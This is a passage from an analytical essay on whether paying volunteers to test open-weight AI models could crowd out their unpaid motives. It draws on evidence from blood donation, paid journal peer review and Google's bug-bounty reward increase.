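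The exception is when users think there is some chance that a single test would be enough, because the first tester might then be decisive. At a cost ratio of 0.1, the trap disappears once they put that chance above 10%.

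## What money does to unpaid contributors

Many people in these experiments volunteered for reasons other than money. Outside the laboratory, curl received more reports after its bounty ended. Chen and colleagues' model adds the reward to people's existing motives, as if the two were independent. If offering money weakens those motives, a small bounty could leave a community with fewer testers than before.

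### How pay can displace a motive

Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying blood donors might reduce the supply of blood. Economists were sceptical at first, but *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) shows how payment could have this effect even if everyone likes money.

In their model, people do good deeds because they care about the result, want the reward, or want to be well regarded by themselves or others. These motives can combine, and onlookers have to guess at them. If someone spends a week testing an AI model unpaid, onlookers will probably guess that they care about safety. If the tester gets $1,000, onlookers can't tell whether the motive was safety or money, so the work earns less respect. This affects everyone who tests, including people who would have done it for free. Offering a reward can therefore reduce total effort,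 possibly with a sharp drop between no reward and a small one. Turning the money down doesn't fully solve the problem, because a refusal can look like showing off.

Psychologists have a different explanation, which is that people infer their own motives from their circumstances. *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci in which students played with a puzzle in three sessions. One group earned money for solving it in the second session. In the third, when nobody was paid, that group spent less time on the puzzle than the others, perhaps because they had come to see the money as their reason for playing.

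Either kind of displacement changes the gain from volunteering to

a × pivotal probability − c + m − d + share of the pool

Here *m* is what enjoyment, duty and reputation are worth to the tester, and *d* is the part of *m* that the offer of money destroys. This extension of Chen and colleagues' formula is new and has not been published. The pool makes testing more attractive only if a tester's share is larger than *d*. Shares shrink as more people test, so the pool makes testing less attractive once more than δ/*d* people split it.

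Suppose a hobbyist has no stake in the outcome but gets $1,300 worth of enjoyment and reputation from a test that costs $1,200. Without a bounty, the hobbyist gains $100 by testing. A $1,680 pool, split equally among testers, reduces the value of each tester's enjoyment and reputation by $400. A lone tester still gains $1,380, but with five testers each gains only $36, less than without a pool, and with six each loses $20. The pool strongly attracts the first hobbyist but could drive some away just as the group reaches its minimum size.

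The twenty users with $12,000 at stake are less fragile. If their $1,200 cost is already net of any enjoyment, and the offer of money destroys $240 of that enjoyment for each user, the pool needed to remove their trap rises from about $1,660 to $2,040. With a $1,680 pool, there would still be a stable state in which fewer than 2% volunteer. The funder can fix this fairly cheaply, but needs to know roughly how large the loss *d* is, and no known study has measured it for people who test AI models.

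### When the payment is very small

Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students at the University of Haifa 45 minutes to solve 50 problems from a test like those used for university admission. Everyone received 60 shekels for turning up. Three of the four groups also earned money for each correct answer, and the lowest rate was about three US cents.

| Payment per correct answer | Average number correct | Students with fewer than 16 correct |
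|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 6 of 40 |
| 0.1 shekels | 23.1 | 11 of 40 |
| 1 shekel | 34.7 | 0 of 40 |
| 3 shekels | 34.1 | 0 of 40 |

In a second experiment, closer to volunteering, pairs of teenagers went door to door collecting for charity. All heard how important the cause was and knew their results would be public. Some pairs were also promised a percentage of what they collected.

| Payment | Average collected | Pairs that collected nothing |
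|---|---|---|
| None | 239 shekels | 3 of 30 |
| 1% | 154 shekels | 9 of 30 |
| 10% | 219 shekels | 2 of 30 |

In both experiments, the smallest payment produced the worst results, and larger payments improved them. But in the charity collection, even pairs paid 10% did not collect more than unpaid pairs. The drops between no payment and the smallest payment are statistically significant only at the 10% level, so they are only suggestive. Much of the difference came from people who made little or no effort. But the ten best pairs also collected less when paid 1% than when unpaid, so the effect was not limited to people who were barely interested.

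Gneezy and Rustichini also tested whether people would predict that a small payment could worsen results. They asked 53 other students to choose between paying a test-taker 0.1 shekels per correct answer and paying nothing. The students earned one shekel for each correct answer the test-taker gave and had to fund any payment from that. Forty-six of them chose to pay, which reduced their earnings and made the results worse. A bounty's funder could easily make the same mistake.

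Whether a payment seems too small depends on what people compare it with. If fifty testers split a $1,680 pool, each would get about $34, which is under 3% of the cost of a test. A funder who expects many testers might do better to offer no money.

### Blood donation

Mellström and Johannesson, in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008), ran what they describe as the first real test of Titmuss's claim about blood. They invited students in Gothenburg to take the health examination that Swedes must pass before giving blood. One group was offered no payment, another was offered 50 kronor (about $7), and a third could keep the 50 kronor or give it to a children's cancer charity.

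| Offer | All | Women |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 43% | 52% |
| 50 kronor | 33% | 30% |
| 50 kronor, with the option of giving it to charity | 44% | 53% |

In every group, about a third of the men agreed. Across all 262 students, the drop from 43% to 33% was not statistically significant. The drop among women was significant, but Mellström and Johannesson had not designed the study to compare men and women, and splitting a small sample this way can produce differences by chance. Still, 29 of the 39 students who agreed under the charity option gave the money away.

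The experiment also left out 98 students who had recently given blood, so its results concern people deciding whether to start, as most potential testers of a new AI model would be. Regular volunteers might react differently.

A later trial used gift cards to reward blood donors. Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011) treats incentives as a useful way to get donations when blood is most needed, and reports no fall in their quality. The one sign of displacement was that donors who received a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. The organiser of a testing scheme should therefore announce any payment in advance and be wary of sending unpaid testers a small, unexpected cheque afterwards.

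Surveys of attitudes seem to favour rewards other than cash. *Not all incentives wash out the warm glow* (2013) used data from fifteen European countries and found that people who favoured paying blood donors were less likely to be donors, while people who favoured non-monetary rewards were more likely to have donated. But people who have given blood for free may be less inclined to think money is necessary, so these correlations don't show how either group would respond to an offer.

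### Paying journal reviewers

Academic peer review is probably the closest match to unpaid model testing. Reviewers are experts who look for weaknesses in other people's work, usually without pay, and the whole field benefits from what they find. One important difference from volunteer testing is that an editor personally invites each reviewer.

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) experimented with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. A $100 reward for meeting a deadline made referees faster, and after the offer ended they were no slower than referees who had the same deadline but had never been offered the reward. A plan to get a community started with a temporary bounty fails if people stop enjoying the work once they have been paid for it, and this result is evidence against such a lasting effect.

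In the best recent trial, reported in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion* (Cotton, Alam and colleagues, 2025), the medical journal *Critical Care Medicine* alternated between offering reviewers $250 for two weeks and offering them nothing for the next two.

| | No payment | $250 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations sent | 301 | 414 |
| Accepted | 48% | 53% |
| Led to a completed review | 42% | 50% |
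| Median time to complete a review | 12 days | 11 days |

The rise in completed reviews was statistically significant but the rise in acceptances was not. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract on the same trial, reports that editors gave the reviews a median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups. If payment weakened any of the reviewers' other motives, the added incentive more than offset the loss.

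The improvement was expensive, though. The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. At the unpaid completion rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175. Each additional review therefore cost over $1,600, because most of the money went to people who would have done the work anyway. A pooled bounty has the same problem in any community that already has some volunteers.

At these completion rates, inviting more people can help more than offering payment. If ten people receive invitations and decide independently, the chance that at least five complete the work is about 62% with payment and 42% without. Inviting fifteen people without payment raises that chance to about 83%. AI testers may well agree less often than medical reviewers, and a test may take much longer than a review. Still, an organiser who knows a few dozen qualified people should probably write to all of them before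 setting up a bounty.

### Payment with a prior agreement

The journal *Biology Open* got much bigger improvements by recruiting and contracting reviewers in advance. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes the pilot, which ran from July to December 2024 with 20 manuscripts and 80 reviewers. Some reviewers received £220 per manuscript, while others received £600 a quarter and agreed to review up to three manuscripts if asked. *Biology Open 2024*, the journal's annual review, reports an average time to first decision of 4.6 working days.

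The retainer is cheaper per review only if a reviewer does all three reviews, so it is not surprising that Gorelick and Clark (2025), in *Fast & Fair peer review*, found payment per manuscript more cost-effective. A retainer would also be less cost-effective for AI testers with rare skills, who might wait months for a model that needed them, though the funder might accept that cost to be sure a biologist is available.

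The journal then made the system its default. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* compares it with conventional review:

| | Conventional | Paid and contracted in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 23% | 67% |
| Accepted invitations that led to a review | 87% | 98% |
| Average working days to first decision | 37.7 | 5.5 |

About 66% of invitations under the new system therefore produced a review, compared with 20% under the old one. Editors also gave low scores to fewer reviews. The payment was only slightly larger than the $250 at *Critical Care Medicine*, where completion rose by about eight percentage points, so money alone is unlikely to explain the threefold increase. Reviewers under the new system had already agreed to take part, knew how quickly they had to work, and got nothing if their review was late or poor.

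The journal did not assign manuscripts at random to the two systems in 2025, and reviewers who sign up in advance are presumably keener than those who don't. Submissions also rose 15%, but Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, cautions that other changes at the journal or a general recovery after the pandemic could have caused the rise. The results still support the closed list from the section on pledges, with payment on delivery.

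In a few cases, the journal had no contracted reviewer on its list with the right expertise and had to go back to conventional review. A list of AI testers could have the same gap in areas with few experts.

Payment may also move reviewers between journals without adding many new ones. *Will Paying Reviewers Ease the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) accepts that payment could make reviewers feel more committed but doubts that the approach can scale. If one journal pays, it may attract people who would otherwise have reviewed for another. A bounty on one open-weight model could similarly draw testers away from the next, which would benefit the funder but do little for the community.

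Finding people who say they are interested may not be the main difficulty. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* (2026) reports that a psychology journal paying $100 per review has attracted more than 500 registered reviewers, though it has published only 50 papers. The journal's founder has had more trouble persuading authors to submit. However, registering takes little effort, so the number of registrations is weak evidence of how many people would review on a given day.

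### Raising pay for people who already expect it

Google has long paid security researchers who report flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened when Google raised the rewards in its main bounty in July 2024. The maximum reward for flaws in the most sensitive products (Tier 0) rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest tier stayed the same.

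The data cover 957 flaws that 487 researchers found in 2023 and 2024. The next table compares the 18 months before the increase with the six months from July. Its rates for Tier 0 and for Tier 2 (less sensitive products) are calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 35.4 | 48.3 |
| Tier 0 flaws | about 0.3 | about 3.3 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 |
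| Tier 2 flaws | about 10 | about 7 |

The total number of flaws rose by 37%, while the average payment per flaw rose by 177%, from about $1,500 to $4,200. Google's monthly spending rose by nearly $150,000, or about $11,500 for each additional flaw. As at the medical journal, much of the extra money paid for work people would have done anyway. But Google also got flaws of higher value, and one Tier 0 flaw could plausibly be worth more than several ordinary ones.

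The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive, and existing researchers also found more of the valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, for whom the work is a major source of income, from people who come across flaws incidentally. The second group needs enough money to make filing a report worth the trouble, but paying them more than that has little effect. Attracting a few unusually productive researchers is less useful for meeting a threshold that counts people than it was for Google, unless each of them is allowed to test several areas.

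The fall in Tier 2 flaws suggests that researchers moved towards the targets for which Google paid more. That is encouraging for a funder who wants to offer more for neglected risk areas, but raising the reward for one area could leave another with too few testers.

It is less certain that the higher rewards caused the overall increase. Two of Google's other bounties, whose posted rewards didn't change, showed no significant rise. But a test for a sudden jump in the total when the rewards changed gave an estimate of 10 extra flaws a month, with a range from 8 fewer to 28 more. The same test found a significant jump for Tier 0 flaws. In October 2024 Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products, which may have brought publicity. Without cloud flaws, the total didn't rise, although the number of high-value flaws still did. Valuable flaws can take months to find, and the number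 left to find changes as Google changes its software.

The study also can't show whether a first payment displaces other motives, because these researchers expected money both before and after the increase. Google's results are consistent with Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments, in which people did more when a low payment was raised, but less when a tiny payment was introduced where there had been none. Evidence from a bounty that tripled its rewards is therefore a poor guide to how a $100 share would affect a community of hobbyists.

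Surveys suggest that open-source contributors and bug hunters have different motives. Gerosa and colleagues (2021) surveyed 242 contributors to open-source software and found that learning and intellectual stimulation were still important motives, and that reputation and social reasons had become more common since the early 2000s. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of bug hunters by Akgul and colleagues (2023) in which rewards were among the most important motives. A pool advertised on a bounty platform will probably reach people who already think of flaws as something to sell. A pool advertised in a model's discussion forum may reach people who were going to test the model for fun, where payment is more likely to displace their existing motives.

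### Credit, charity and computing time

*Social rewards in the volunteer's dilemma in everyday life* (Tham, Hashimoto and Karasawa, 2022) asked 582 people to judge colleagues in imagined workplace situations. They rated volunteers as more moral and competent than people who held back, especially when everyone else in the group had held back. So in a volunteer's dilemma, recognition, like a shared pool, gives the most to someone who volunteers alone, and it costs the organiser very little. However, the study did not test whether the prospect of praise made anyone volunteer.

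In Bénabou and Tirole's model, making good deeds more visible generally encourages them until onlookers start to suspect that people are doing them for the attention. The model also predicts that people who mainly want to avoid shame become more willing to volunteer as others do, while those who want to stand out become less willing. Most users of an open-weight model have a good excuse for not testing it, such as lacking the skill or the hardware, so there is little shame in staying out. Credit will therefore probably work best for the first few testers, when a community most needs it.

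Chetty and colleagues also told one group of journal referees that the journal would publish their review times, and that group became somewhat faster. Publicity had a smaller effect than cash, but it worked especially well on tenured professors, who responded less to money. Senior researchers might similarly prefer a named credit in a public test report to a few hundred dollars. They would also need to receive credit for tests that find nothing.

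Piao and colleagues note that bug hunters consistently complain about slow replies, disputes over how serious a flaw is, and a lack of feedback. Gneezy and Rustichini, reviewing older psychology experiments, report that praise for good work strengthened people's interest and criticism weakened it. An organiser who can't afford a large pool could at least answer reports promptly and tell testers what happened to their findings.

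A funder could also easily copy the charity option from the Swedish experiment, at no extra cost, by letting each tester keep their share, give it away, or assign it to the project's maintainers. People who need the money could take it, while those worried about looking greedy could publicly pass it on.

Computing time works differently because it lowers *c*. If $300 of a $1,200 test goes on renting graphics processors, a grant of computing time cuts the tester's cost to $900. This helps skilled, enthusiastic people who lack hardware, and it may seem less like a wage than cash does. The trap remains, though, because someone who tests alone still loses $900. A fixed grant for every applicant could also attract people who want free processors for their own projects, so the funder would need to cap the number of grants or run the tests on its own machines.

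Access is a weaker reward for testing open-weight models than closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model once it is out. But there is often a period of some weeks before the weights come out, as there was with Mistral Large 4, when a developer could give proven volunteers early access. The volunteers would get something that others wanted, and users would get some test results by release day.

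### Do equal shares seem fair?

Equal shares are simple, and the funder doesn't have to judge whose work was best, but they pay the same for unequal work. If five people split $1,680, each gets $336. A $1,200 test takes 12 hours at $100 an hour, so a tester who does the minimum earns $28 an hour. One who stays for 36 hours because the model is behaving strangely earns about $9 an hour and has to watch the others receive the same $336.

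Testers' output can differ by much more than that. In Google's data, a few contributors found a large share of the high-value flaws, and most newcomers never found one. At the OLMo event, one person earned almost a third of the money. If the most productive testers think an equal split is unfair, they may go to contests that pay by results, and the pool will keep the testers who do just enough to qualify.

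Paying testers by the hour or by the finding would reward slow work or easy finds. A funder could instead split the money equally among everyone who meets a published standard and use the public report to give credit. The report could list what each tester did, including careful work that found nothing, and name whoever found the most serious flaw. Productive testers would get more recognition, and everyone's share of the pool would stay the same.

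Describing the money as a contribution to costs might also help. A tester may feel insulted by $336 as a wage for 36 hours but not as help with the processor bill. Gneezy and Rustichini believe that what people thought a payment was for mattered in their experiments, though they did not test different descriptions of the same sum. A funder could do so cheaply by offering the same share under each description to different groups of potential testers, offering a third group no money, and counting how many in each group finish a test.
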